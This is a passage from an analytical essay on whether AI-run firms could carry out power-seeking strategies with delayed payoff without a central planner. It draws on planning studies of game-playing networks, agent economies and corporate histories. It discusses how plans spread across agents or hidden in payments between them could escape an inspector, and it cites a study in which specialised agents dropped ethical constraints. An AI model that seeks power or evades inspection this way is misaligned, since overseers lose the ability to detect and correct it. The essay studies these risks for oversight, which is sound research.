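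Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that had also learned without an explicit model. Parts of its memory store the direction a box will move from each square. The connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model, and they extend a route square by square. When a route reaches an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can replace them.

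These networks learned to plan from rewards, which is strong evidence that end-to-end training can create foresight, but not that it always does. Every Sokoban level has a different layout, so a memorised sequence of moves is of little use, whereas it could work for a firm that faces the same shortage in every run. The networks' internal grid also matches the grid of the puzzle, which may make plans easier to form. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

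### A chess network without its search procedure

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search that explores many possible continuations before each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search. This part passes a position once through 15 layers and gives a probability for each legal move. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

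They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, they replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Some of the largest effects came from the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In one layer, replacing the activity on that square lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square where the two positions differed, the most important other square had an average effect large enough to take that probability only from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random connections.

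The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares several lines, as a planner must. They also chose puzzles that probably require looking ahead, so we can't infer from their results how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

This network is also weaker evidence about end-to-end training than the Sokoban agents are, because it learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. Its look-ahead may therefore be a compressed form of planning that a separate planner had already done.

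A later study of the same network shows that look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers rank the winning move first but the network outputs a different one. The look-ahead mechanism works much the same on these puzzles as on the solved ones. Most of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted the late layers' bias toward safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

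An inspector may therefore find a plan inside a firm that doesn't explain what the firm does. Every year, a strategy agent may recommend buying a supplier and the finance agent may reject the proposal. If the firm eventually buys a supplier for its land, the plan existed but didn't cause the purchase. To test whether the plan affects the firm's decisions, the inspector would have to change it and see whether the decisions change too, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

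### Whether such a network plans at all

People who agree on how a game network works still disagree about whether it plans. The Go program AlphaGo combined networks with a search procedure. The search simulates the results of different moves, and giving it more time generally leads to a better choice. The network alone does a fixed amount of computation, so extra time doesn't change its answer. On a strict view, AlphaGo plans only when it uses the search, because planning means improving a decision through simulation without further training. Those who hold this view add that planning takes many steps in sequence, and a network with few layers can perform only a few.

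On a looser view, a system plans if something like a simulation happens inside it and the result influences its output. A single pass through a network could do this in principle. Larger networks with more training might learn to do it because it is the simplest way to score well.

The Sokoban agent meets both the strict and the looser condition for planning, since its routes improve when it has more time. Jenner and colleagues' results show that a single pass can include some look-ahead, so the chess network meets the looser condition at least partly, but doesn't meet the strict one.

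The looser condition may be enough for the question of power-seeking. If an agent buys a component maker because something inside it predicts that rivals will then depend on the firm, it hardly matters whether another hour of computation would improve the prediction. The strict condition matters more for how far a firm can go beyond its training, because a system that improves with time can find plans that weren't in its first answer. Language-model agents can often do this, even if a single pass can't, because they write down intermediate steps and reread them. A company of such agents can also have them revise each other's draft plans.

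### A dilemma for the end-to-end reply

Defenders of the argument can use these findings to pose a dilemma for the end-to-end reply. Suppose a trained firm carries out the supplier strategy. If it was rewarded for doing so during training, the reply explains how it learned to repeat the strategy but not how the firm first found it. If it never carried out the strategy in training, it must have worked the strategy out from a model, so training has built a planner. Either way, the firm could have discovered a new strategy without foresight only by luck.

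Critics can accept the first half of the dilemma if training includes enough simulated runs for luck to be likely. The second half agrees with Elster's two-step account, in which a process without foresight produces a system that has it. The dilemma therefore does not refute end-to-end training as an explanation of where foresight comes from. It challenges only the claim that trained agents can find new strategies with delayed payoff without foresight. To refute that claim, its two halves must also cover every possibility, and there are at least three ways they may not.

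Temporal-difference learning attaches value to situations, so a firm can combine parts of different runs. Suppose that in some training runs, firms make the first four decisions correctly but miss the shortage profit. In other runs, firms start out owning a component maker with its staff intact, and some make the last two decisions correctly and profit. The value of owning the maker can then pass back to the first four decisions, and the trained firm may make all six correctly, although no firm did so in any run.

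This also makes exploration much easier. If agents choose at random, they get the first four decisions right once in 10,000 attempts and the last two right once in 100, so about 10,100 attempts can replace a million. Value estimates are enough, so no part of the firm has to compare sequences of actions. But the situation in the middle has to be the same in both kinds of run, or the agents will learn a misleading value.

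A firm can also carry a habit over from similar cases. A purchasing agent that has learned to secure scarce materials in many industries may buy a component maker the first time it has the chance. In the reward-gaming experiments described earlier, this kind of carry-over occurred at low rates, so it could produce an occasional step but would rarely produce six in a row.

Finally, a firm can copy the results of someone else's planning. The chess network learned from an earlier engine's searches and can apply what it learned to positions those searches never covered. Likewise, a language model that has read about planned takeovers can apply the rules of thumb behind them to a new industry. In this case, the foresight was outside the firm, so an inspector who searched the firm for a planner might not find one.

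The dilemma therefore leaves out some possibilities. A defender could repair the first half by saying that the firm had experienced every part of the strategy, or had learned from someone who planned it. But the defender would then concede that a firm without a planner can carry out a combination of steps that is new to everyone. Luck and planning are the only remaining explanations when a strategy resembles nothing in the firm's training and contains no recognisable situation where separate experiences could meet, which is true of only some strategies with delayed payoff.

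A planner can adapt to a new obstacle without fresh trial and error, so one way to look for a planner in a particular firm is to change a single fact and watch how the firm responds. If every agent learns of a new law that makes takeovers last two years instead of six months, a planner can start building the cash reserve earlier, while agents that rely on learned values or habits may start at the usual time. Bush and colleagues report similar examples, in which the Sokoban agent formed plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared.

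Neither result of such a test would be conclusive. A firm without a planner could pass if its training had included many changes in the law, because its agents might have learned a separate habit for each. A firm with a planner could fail for the same reason the chess network did, if a preference for safe decisions overrode its plan.

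## Whether one component must hold the whole plan

Even if something in a firm has to link the steps of the supplier strategy to the payoff, the link may not be in a single component. Under Premise 6, it must be, because only a component that represents the whole goal can supply it. An inspector who relied on this premise would look for one agent with one aim, and could miss a link made of payments between agents, narrow plans that happen to fit together, or a plan that the agents have read.

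### Payments between agents

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a program made of many simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a numerical strength. When several rules have their conditions met, each bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rules that set up the situation, and receives a payment in turn if another rule acts on the result. Rules that are active when a reward arrives share it. Holland compares each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if his customers pay him at least as much as he pays his suppliers.

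In the supplier firm, the sales agent acts last and receives the shortage profit of 100. If each agent pays the one before it 90% of what it expects to receive, the payments settle at these amounts.

| Agent | Receives | Pays to the agent before it | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Engineering | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Personnel | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 |
| Acquisitions | 72.9 | 65.6 | 7.3 |
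| Purchasing | 65.6 | 59.0 | 6.6 |
| Finance | 59.0 | – | 59.0 |

If each agent expects what it received last time, only the sales agent earns anything from the first successful run. It pays the engineering agent on the second, and the finance agent gets its first payment on the sixth. Payments move back one decision per successful run, as value did in temporal-difference learning.

The engineering agent knows only that it can buy control of a firm with a well-staffed component maker for 81 and sell control for 90 after expanding the plant. It doesn't know why the sales agent pays 90. The finance agent knows even less about the shortage, having learned only that a full cash reserve sells for 59. No agent represents the whole strategy, yet each has a reason to carry out its step.

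Such a firm also adapts slowly. If shortages stop occurring, the sales agent loses money at once, but the finance agent still receives 59 on each of the next four runs. With three-year runs, it keeps building reserves for another twelve years. A planner that learned of the change could stop immediately.

Holland suggests shortening the delay with a rule that stays active throughout the sequence, such as one for "going home" that lasts from the decision to leave until arrival, whatever errands come in between. This rule gains strength when the reward arrives. The next time the sequence runs, it passes some of that strength to the opening rule, which activates it. In the supplier firm, a standing project to secure components could do the same, so that the finance agent would receive a payment on the second run instead of the sixth. The project would span the whole strategy without listing its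 steps or predicting their results. Such a project comes close to the single component that premise 6 requires, but the firm could learn without one.

The payments can fail even when the strategy is profitable. Suppose each of the six steps costs 15 and the strategy earns 100, for a gain of 10. If every agent deducts its cost and pays 90% of the rest to the agent before it, the finance agent receives about 3.8 for a reserve that costs 15, so it stops saving and the strategy fails. If the agents passed on everything left after their costs, the finance agent would receive 25 and the strategy would continue.

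Payments also work only if each agent can judge what it buys. Holland considers a rule that collects payments without doing anything useful. A personnel agent, for example, might report that the engineers will stay without having done anything to keep them. If the engineering agent can see that they are leaving, it doesn't buy, and the idle personnel agent loses what it paid for its turn. But in the strict version of the supplier example, a wrong pay package looks like the right one until the shortage begins, so the engineering agent pays the same for both, and the payments can't separate good personnel agents from bad ones.

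### Economies of simple programs

*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) tested payments on much longer tasks. Each problem had four stacks of coloured blocks, and one stack was a template. A system had to copy the template by moving blocks one at a time between the other three stacks, then declare that it had finished. It earned a reward only if the finished copy was correct.

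In this economy, called Hayek, the agents were small programs that began as random code. In each auction, every agent simulated the moves its code would make and bid according to the resulting position. The highest bidder paid the previous winner, made its moves and sold control to the next winner. Agents that lost too much money disappeared, and rich ones produced mutated copies of themselves.

In the best run, the economy solved almost 90% of problems with a template of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, each making tens of moves. No competing method solved problems with more than eight blocks. The agents had specialised. Some cleared away wrong blocks, others added right ones and a few declared the copy finished, but no agent had a sequence that ran from the initial position to the end.

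This counts against the idea that one component must hold the whole plan, but less clearly against premise 6, which is about the goal. Agents bid more when more blocks were already correct, so each had a measure of progress towards the whole goal. In the best runs, Baum and Durdanovic supplied an instruction that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the economy evolved an approximate count and solved problems of about 50 blocks. When they added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the economy evolved the exact count, but it ran so slowly that after a week it reliably solved only 20-block problems.

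The economy also used foresight. Before any block moved, each auction used an accurate simulation to compare hundreds of short sequences of moves. This is planning in the strict sense, although each plan covered only a small part of the task.

The results also depended on strict payment rules. In Holland's scheme, a rule can profit just by being active when a reward arrives, even if it does harm. Baum and Durdanovic prevented this by letting only one agent at a time own the whole situation and by ensuring that every payment one agent made went to another. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* also attributes Hayek's greater stability to closing such loopholes. When Baum and Durdanovic let lower bidders sometimes win, the economy never solved more than six blocks. When errors in their software let agents create money, cooperation disappeared. A firm could similarly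 lose the supplier strategy if it paid the personnel agent a bonus for every new employee, whether or not the engineering agent needed them.

### Agents that maximise only the next sale

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, asked when agents that pursue only their own gains will together choose the best actions for the group. Their agents bid at every step, and the winner at time t gains

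rₜ + γ × (highest bid at t + 1) − (second-highest bid at t)

Here rₜ is any immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. The winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own, which removes the usual reason to bid less than the value of the right to act.

They prove that the group acts optimally if each agent bids the full long-run value of its action, and that no agent can gain by being the only one to bid differently. In their design, every agent has at least one duplicate that can take the same action. The duplicates bid equally at this equilibrium, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and no money appears or vanishes between steps.

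The proof does not guarantee that agents will learn these bids. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but they bid 100 and 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, while the better one would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the group stays with the worse action. A duplicate of the worse agent would help, because the winner would then have to pay the duplicate's bid.

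Chang and colleagues tested the design on a row of six positions. An agent moved the group left or right, and the group earned 0.8 if it reached the far end within 20 moves. Groups without duplicates failed to learn the best policy. In two of the three payment schemes, their bids fell almost to zero, so hardly any of the reward was passed back to earlier agents. With duplicates, bids under the same two schemes passed the final reward back to the start. The group that learned most efficiently used a scheme in which each winner received exactly what the next winner paid, which was the second-highest bid.

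Each of these agents had only a learned rule that turned the current position into a bid, with no count of progress and no simulation. It needed to maximise only its gain from the present auction. These agents are a clearer counterexample to premise 6 than the block-stacking economy, though their task was far shorter.

It also exposes a weakness in the six-agent firm. The firm has only one sales agent, which could offer the engineering agent 1 instead of 90 because no rival could outbid it. Credit would then stop at the sales department. To pass credit further back, the firm would need competing agents in each department or a rule that fixes the payments.

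In all these economies, the winner buys control of the entire situation, so it has to price everything the firm has done. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose a market in which agents trade separate goods instead. The personnel agent would then have to value only the engineers' contracts. But Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that prices are hard to compute when one good's value depends on having another, and they assume a method for finding those prices. The six decisions are an extreme case of this dependence, since each is worthless without the other five.

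### An economy of language-model agents

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a similar economy from language-model agents. The agents all used the same fixed model but had different written instructions, bids and wealth. The system replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, often by correcting the instructions that had failed, and created variants of rich agents.

In a financial research test, each agent in the population could use only one of four tools. The population's accuracy rose from 45% to 60% over 30 training tasks, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. On mathematics problems, the best run reached 57.0%, above the 51.9% reported for the same model working alone, but the average run reached 43.9%.

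Qi and colleagues also tested the financial-research system with parts removed. The full system averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions and to 26.0% without new agents that explored different behaviour. The new instructions these agents brought therefore seem to have mattered more than the auctions. This is weak evidence that an economy can replace planning, especially since the population for the mathematics task started with agents assigned to plan.

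### Payments start after the first success

Until the firm first profits from a shortage, the sales agent has no reason to pay for an expanded plant, so every price in the chain is zero. The payments solve credit assignment, but the firm still needs another way to find the strategy.

The experiments made the first success easy. If a move left from the first position had no effect, a group that moved left or right at random along the row of six positions would reach the end in about 45% of runs. Baum and Durdanovic presented only one-block problems until an agent solved one, then increased the number of blocks as the economy improved. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that an earlier version of the system learned to solve block problems of any size when it received intermediate rewards and simple features of the position.

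Learning stopped where no such path existed. For example, the economy learned to solve part of a Rubik's cube and then stalled. Each further improvement needed a longer piece of code that would not undo the earlier work, and Baum and Durdanovic report that these pieces became exponentially harder to find.

Qi and colleagues prove that bids in their kind of economy approach the true value of acting. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps returning and that, whenever the present bids are too low, a nearly optimal newcomer has some positive chance of appearing. A chance of one in a million would satisfy the second condition. The theorem could therefore hold for the supplier firm even if the firm took millions of years to reach the state it describes. Payments undermine premise 6 but not premise 3, which says that the sequence is too unlikely to arise by chance.

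### Foresight confined to a department

A firm may also contain planners whose goals are narrower than the result they bring about. Suppose the purchasing agent's task is to prevent stoppages. It predicts the shortage, compares holding more stock, signing a long contract and buying the supplier, and recommends buying the supplier because an independent one might break its contract when prices rise.

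The finance agent's task is to earn more on idle cash. The firm has $390 million in the bank at 4%, which earns $15.6 million a year. The component maker from the staged purchase earns $24 million a year and would cost $390 million, including a 30% premium. The finance agent approves the takeover because it adds $8.4 million a year. When the shortage comes, the firm's rivals depend on it for components, although neither agent had the goal of making the firm powerful.

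This case does not refute line 5 of the argument, because the purchasing agent used a model to look three years ahead. Whether it refutes line 7 depends on how we describe the goal. If the goal is uninterrupted production, it does not, because the purchasing agent represents all of that goal and an inspector could find it there. But the case does refute line 7 if the goal is power over rivals, which no agent represents. The second description is the one that matters for power-seeking, so when foresight is partial, the last step of the argument fails in the case where people would most like to use it.

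A defender could reply that control of a supplier is itself a form of power, and that the purchasing agent chose it as a means, as Carlsmith expects of AI systems. This is true of the takeover, but not of the rivals' dependence, which may not appear in the purchasing agent's model at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the common inference that agents will pursue power because it would help them reach their goals. The inference is even harder to justify in the supplier firm, because the power helps the firm as a whole while the agents that produce it pursue something else.

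An inspector could test whether the firm wants secure supply or power over its rivals by offering it a cheap contract that guarantees its components but leaves the maker free to supply the firm's rivals. A purchasing agent concerned only with stoppages would take the contract if it trusted the guarantee, while one seeking power over rivals would still prefer the takeover. A company with only narrow goals may gain power by accident, but it has no general reason to keep or extend that power once its departments have what they need.

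The plans could be narrower still. The finance agent might hold cash to protect the firm's credit rating, the personnel agent might raise pay to reduce recruitment costs, and the engineering agent might expand the plant to meet a capacity target. Each step would then bring a benefit by the department's own measure. This is the reply from small steps again, with internal targets replacing profits. If someone chose the targets so that the steps would fit together, that person supplied the foresight. Otherwise the steps fit together by luck, though much less luck is needed than before. If the purchasing agent's plan gets four decisions right and the other two match by chance, one attempt in 100 succeeds. If a thousand firms each tried once every three years, about three would succeed each year.

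There is some evidence that dividing a task narrows what agents consider. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found in transcripts that agents with specialised roles reasoned about their own sub-problems and dropped ethical constraints on the whole task. However, each organisation received its business goal as a single assignment, and in the software teams a project manager divided it up. The experiments therefore don't show a long strategy forming without anyone in charge of it.

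### Planning as a team

Human teams often work with plans that no member knows in full. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* summarises the SharedPlans theory of collaboration, which Grosz, Kraus and Sidner developed. In a full shared plan, all members agree on the main steps, but only the subgroup responsible for a step has to know how to carry it out. The others believe that the subgroup has a way to do it. Usually a team has only a partial plan and fills in the rest as it goes.

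If the supplier firm worked like this, all six agents might know that the firm intends to own a component maker before the shortage, but only the personnel agent would know which pay package keeps the engineers. Other details would also be spread across the firm. An inspector could find the goal more easily because six agents would hold it instead of one.

A group can also plan when no member plans or knows even the outline of the plan. The finance agent could predict the reserve that each share of profit would produce and send the figures to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent could predict which makers the firm could then afford and pass the results on. Finally, the sales agent would predict the profit from each sequence, and the firm would choose the best one before spending any money. Each agent would need a model of only its own step, but the group would be a planner in the strict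 sense because together the agents would compare whole sequences.

Premise 6 is therefore false even if we accept that a firm needs a planner. An inspector who examined the six agents separately would find only short-range forecasters, and would have to read the messages between them to find the plan. That may be feasible if the agents write to one another in ordinary language, because the inspector could recognize a forecast of next year's reserve. But if the personnel agent simply pays the acquisitions agent 72.9, the inspector can't tell from the amount that the payment concerns a shortage.

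### Plans that agents have read

Suppose the firm's agents are built on language models, and that what they have read about firms buying their suppliers raises the chance of the right option from one in ten to one half at each decision. If the choices are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64

This is 15,625 times the chance for agents that choose at random. If each firm made one attempt every three years, a thousand firms would have about five successes a year between them, but a single firm would wait 192 years on average for one.

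Reading also gives end-to-end training some successes to learn from. About 12% of groups of eight simulated attempts would contain a success, so the first useful comparison would come after eight or nine groups on average instead of 125,000. But training might still discourage the purchase, because agents that are right half the time fall just short of the 55% reliability needed for it to pay for itself at the costs assumed earlier.

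The six choices are unlikely to be independent, since the agents may use the same model and recall the same case. If all six follow the same account each time, and it is correct half the time, they succeed in half their attempts. If the only account they know contains a mistake, they may all repeat it and never succeed. Rivals whose agents have read the same account may also bid for the same component makers, which raises the price.

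The chip-design experiment by Qi and colleagues may involve an inherited plan. Their agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on a chip. For the hardest parts, the best solutions repeatedly kept partial results in fast memory until they were complete. Engineers already knew this pattern, but the agents received neither a template for it nor a direct reward for using it.

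Qi and colleagues conclude that market selection can discover reusable structure, but the pattern may instead have come from the language model's training text. On their measure of energy and delay, where lower is better, a specialised search method scored 80.2, a single agent with the same language model 43.1 and the economy 39.3. The single agent's improvement over the specialised method was thus about nine-tenths as large as the economy's. This would be expected if most of the benefit came from what the model had learned in training, but the model could also have worked out good designs from the results of its trials. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a model whose training text did not describe the pattern.

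### Whether an inherited plan counts as foresight

A defender of the argument can say that an agent has foresight even if it learned its predictive model from others, because the definition of foresight doesn't require the model to come from a particular source. An engineer who learned physics from a textbook still plans when she designs a bridge. Similarly, an acquisitions agent that has read why shortages favour firms with their own suppliers can use that knowledge to predict the effects of a takeover.

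A critic can answer that an agent may take the step only because firms in such accounts take it next, as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. Any foresight would then have been the account writer's, and perhaps even the writer had none. A firm might have bought a component maker for its land and survived a shortage by luck, and a business historian might later have called the purchase a brilliant plan. An agent that copied the purchase would be carrying out a plan that nobody had made in advance.

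Each description can fit some agents, or some of the steps a single agent takes. Suppose engineers develop a substitute that will make the component unnecessary before the shortage begins. An agent that uses what it has read to make predictions will call off the takeover, but one that follows a familiar sequence may go ahead with it.

If inherited plans count as foresight, premise 4 still stands, but an inspector learns little from finding such foresight. Any capable language model has been trained on accounts of how firms used takeovers, monopolies and scarce materials to gain power, so its knowledge of these strategies is not evidence that the company is pursuing one. If inherited plans do not count, premise 4 omits imitation, and a company could repeat a known route to power without a planner or an agent that aims at power.

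### Strategies that nobody has written down

A defender can avoid this problem by restricting the argument to novel strategies, but novelty is a matter of degree. If firms in other industries have already bought their suppliers, buying the maker of a newly invented component is new only in its details. Other strategies combine familiar steps in a way nobody has described, or include a step nobody has described.

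One way to measure novelty is by how likely agents are to choose the right sequence, given what they have read. Suppose reading gives them an even chance of getting some of the six decisions right but doesn't help with the others, where their chance remains one in ten.

| Decisions on which reading gives no help | Average attempts | Average time for 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | about 10 weeks |
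| 1 | 320 | about 1 year |
| 2 | 1,600 | about 5 years |
| 3 | 8,000 | 24 years |
| 4 | 40,000 | 120 years |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 3,000 years |

An industry without foresight can therefore find a strategy with one or two unfamiliar steps. Reading can also make a strategy harder to find. If business books contain strong advice against the right option at two decisions, agents might choose it only one time in a hundred at each. With an even chance of choosing correctly at each of the other four, they would need 160,000 attempts on average, a hundred times as many as if they had chosen at random at the two decisions covered by the advice.

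General principles complicate the count. An agent that has never read about withholding a particular component may still know that the owner of a scarce input can bargain for better terms. This could raise its chance of choosing the right option at a decision that no text covers. But to get from the principle to the option, it has to work out what withholding the component would lead to, so it still needs foresight, which its reading makes possible.

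The argument is most convincing for strategies with several decisions of this kind, provided that each step has a cost, few options work and the firm can't see whether it is getting closer. Neither payments between agents nor imitation can explain the first success of such a strategy. That leaves great luck or some form of prediction. But the prediction could be divided among departments or passed along in a relay, so for these strategies the argument supports line 5 but not line 7.

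It is hard to prove that nobody has written a strategy down, because a language model's training text is too large to read and a search for the exact strategy would miss similar ones from other fields, such as military history. An inspector could instead give the bare model the company's situation many times and count how often it proposes the whole sequence. If the sequence never appeared in 300,000 independent answers, the inspector could be about 95% confident that its probability was below one in 100,000. If the company then carried out the strategy at its first attempt, that would need an explanation other than what its agents had read. If the sequence appeared often, it would not be novel for these agents, but the inspector still wouldn't know whether the model had remembered it or worked it out.

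## What human firms and AI-run firms have done

Both replies depend on facts about firms. A firm can build a long strategy from small steps only if partial versions of it are useful on their own. It can learn such a strategy from final results only if it sees enough results and can tell good ones from bad. The history of human firms offers some evidence on both conditions, and recent trials show how AI agents behave when they run a business.

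### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel pioneered the DRAM, a kind of memory chip, in the early 1970s. In 1985 it announced that it would stop supplying DRAMs, and by 1992 it was the largest chip maker in the world, having refocused on microprocessors. Someone who compared the Intel of the early 1970s with the Intel of 1992 might suspect that it had followed a plan for many years.

Robert Burgelman, who studies corporate strategy, gave a different explanation in *Fading Memories* (1994). Intel gave factory capacity to whichever product earned the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. As memory prices fell, managers following this rule moved capacity to microprocessors. By his account, mid-level managers had in effect taken Intel out of DRAMs by 1984, before top management endorsed the decision.

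Such a rule is a form of local search. Suppose a wafer of memory chips earns $200 and a wafer of microprocessors earns $1,000 (both figures are invented). Switching 1,000 wafers a month from memory chips to microprocessors then adds $800,000 to that month's profit, and nobody has to predict the market for personal computers.

*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's factories, supports the order of events. By 1984 DRAMs made up only 5% of Intel's sales and consistently lost money. That November, Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, who ran the company, decided not to produce a newly designed DRAM. *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005), a teaching case, also describes top management as still facing the choice at the end of 1984. Most of the shift away from DRAMs had therefore happened before the formal decision.

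In Lécuyer's history, however, top management played a larger part in the shift. When orders exceeded capacity in about 1983, the head of component production and the head of the factories reserved capacity for the most advanced and profitable chips and paid Japanese firms to make the oldest ones. Moore and Grove supported this, but they may have done so only for that year's profit, so their support is not evidence that they foresaw the exit.

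Current profit was also a poor guide to future profit. Intel's most profitable products at the time were EPROMs, another kind of memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. Starting in autumn 1984, Japanese competitors cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months, and the price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3. A firm that followed margins would have put capacity into EPROMs shortly before they became unprofitable.

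The exit from DRAMs is therefore weak evidence that firms can carry out delayed-payoff strategies without foresight, because the payoff was not delayed. Rumelt points out in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that the microprocessor business was already profitable and growing, which made it easier to leave memory. The case does support the reply from small steps, since a series of reallocations that each paid off immediately changed what kind of company Intel was.

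A better candidate for a delayed-payoff strategy is Intel's decision in 1985 to be the only maker of its 386 microprocessor. Until then, chip makers had licensed at least one other manufacturer to produce a new chip so that customers would accept it. Intel risked losing customers by refusing to do this, and it had to make its factories far more reliable to convince them to rely on a single supplier. The large gains came with the boom in personal computers in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

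Moore gave a reason for this decision in the annual report for 1986. He wrote that by licensing earlier processors, Intel had lost control over a generation of products and created its own competitors. He was using a simple causal model, drawn from a past failure, to choose a step with later benefits. This fits the claim that costly early steps need foresight. But some parts of the strategy brought early benefits. Craig Barrett, the new head of manufacturing, had orders to halve production costs in 1985 and again in 1986, which would have made sense for any product.

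So Intel may have needed different processes for different parts of the change. Burgelman and Christensen (2015), in *Intel Corporation's Internal Ecology of Strategy Making (Abridged)*, present the company as an example of strategy that emerges from how a firm allocates resources. They also hold that a chief executive must recognise what is happening in time to transform the company. Like the surviving firms in Alchian's argument, Intel is famous because it succeeded, so its record is weak evidence of how often such foresight is correct.

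### General Motors and Fisher Body

General Motors bought 60% of Fisher Body, a supplier of car bodies, in 1919 and the other 40% in 1926. Economists often use the case to explain why firms buy their suppliers, but they disagree about the reasons.

In a 1978 article on vertical integration, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the best-known explanation of why General Motors bought the remaining shares of Fisher Body. (Alchian had earlier argued that profitable firms may survive without foresight.) In 1919 General Motors had agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. "Cost" left out interest on capital. An extra $100 of wages therefore raised the price by $117.60, so Fisher Body gained by using workers instead of machines. According to the article, demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected, and Fisher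 Body exploited the formula and refused to build its plants next to General Motors' plants. General Motors bought the remaining shares to end the problem.

Ronald Coase disputed this in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He argued that Fisher Body had built plants near General Motors' plants, and he found no good evidence that it had exploited General Motors. Robert Freeland argued in *Creating Hold-Up through Vertical Integration* (2000) that General Motors mainly wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, whose skills it needed. On his account, the purchase gave the brothers more bargaining power within General Motors, so it did not solve the problem that Klein and his co-authors described.

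None of these accounts describes the 1919 stake as the first half of a plan to buy the whole company. Klein argues that the second purchase solved a problem the first agreement had unexpectedly created, while Freeland argues that it responded to a later worry about losing the brothers. The history therefore resembles the stepwise supplier purchase, in which each stage has its own reason.

The executives were not necessarily doing local search, since people who sign a ten-year contract usually have some idea of what they will need. General Motors seems to have made two plans of moderate length, which together had the effect of a longer one. This possibility lies between the two sides of the debate, because the firm used foresight at each stage but nobody had to foresee the final result.

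The dispute also shows how hard it is to infer a plan from a purchase. This is one of the most closely examined takeovers in business history, and scholars who have studied the contracts and company records still disagree about its motive. An inspector who knew only that an AI-run company had bought a supplier would have much less evidence.

### What firms learn from acquisitions

The reply from end-to-end training assumes that a firm receives a final score and adjusts its behaviour to it, but managers often don't know how well an acquisition turned out. Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, argues that when decisions are rare and complex, managers may misjudge which actions caused a result and may not even know whether the result was good. Once a firm has absorbed an acquired company, that company no longer has separate accounts, so its contribution is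 hard to measure.

The term "superstitious learning" goes back to experiments in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons at regular intervals, regardless of what they did. The pigeons began to repeat whatever they had been doing just before the food arrived, such as walking in circles, which means they had assigned credit to actions that had no effect.

An earlier version of Zollo's study, *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), describes the data. In 1996 he surveyed the 250 largest bank holding companies in the United States, and 51 replied. He excluded banks with incomplete answers or too few acquisitions to compare, which left 29 banks and 167 acquisitions, mostly of other banks, over about ten years.

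Managers rated each past acquisition on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared these ratings with the acquiring bank's share returns over the next three years, relative to companies of similar size and valuation. The correlation was 0.063, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the ratings account for about 0.4% of the variation in returns. A bank that repeated whatever its managers considered a success would be learning from ratings that were almost unrelated to its returns.

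Zollo also found that the larger the share of earlier acquisitions that managers considered successful, the worse the bank's returns were after the next one. This relationship became stronger as banks gained experience, though the number of earlier acquisitions had no significant effect by itself. Zollo's explanation is that confidence can grow faster than competence, so experienced managers apply old routines to acquisitions where those routines don't fit.

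He gives the example of Banc One, which had often moved newly acquired banks onto its own computer systems. It then bought a Colorado bank that was already changing systems. Banc One tried to handle both changes at once and went through a long period of instability. The routine had worked before, but it did not include a model of when it would fail.

Varied experience and written knowledge both reduced the harm. Zollo measured variety by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability, and written knowledge by counting tools such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. Having one standard deviation more of these tools than average fully offset the harm associated with past success. Zollo suggests that writing a manual exposes mistaken assumptions because managers have to state which actions lead to which results.

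The study covers only one industry in one country, and one person at each bank gave the ratings, years after many of the deals. Share returns over three years depend on much besides a single acquisition, so a low correlation may partly reflect a poor measure of success. Banks that wrote more manuals may also have been better managed in other ways. Still, the results are a serious problem for learning by outcome alone. The average bank contributed about six acquisitions to the sample, while by the earlier calculation it would take thousands of firms to detect a modest effect.

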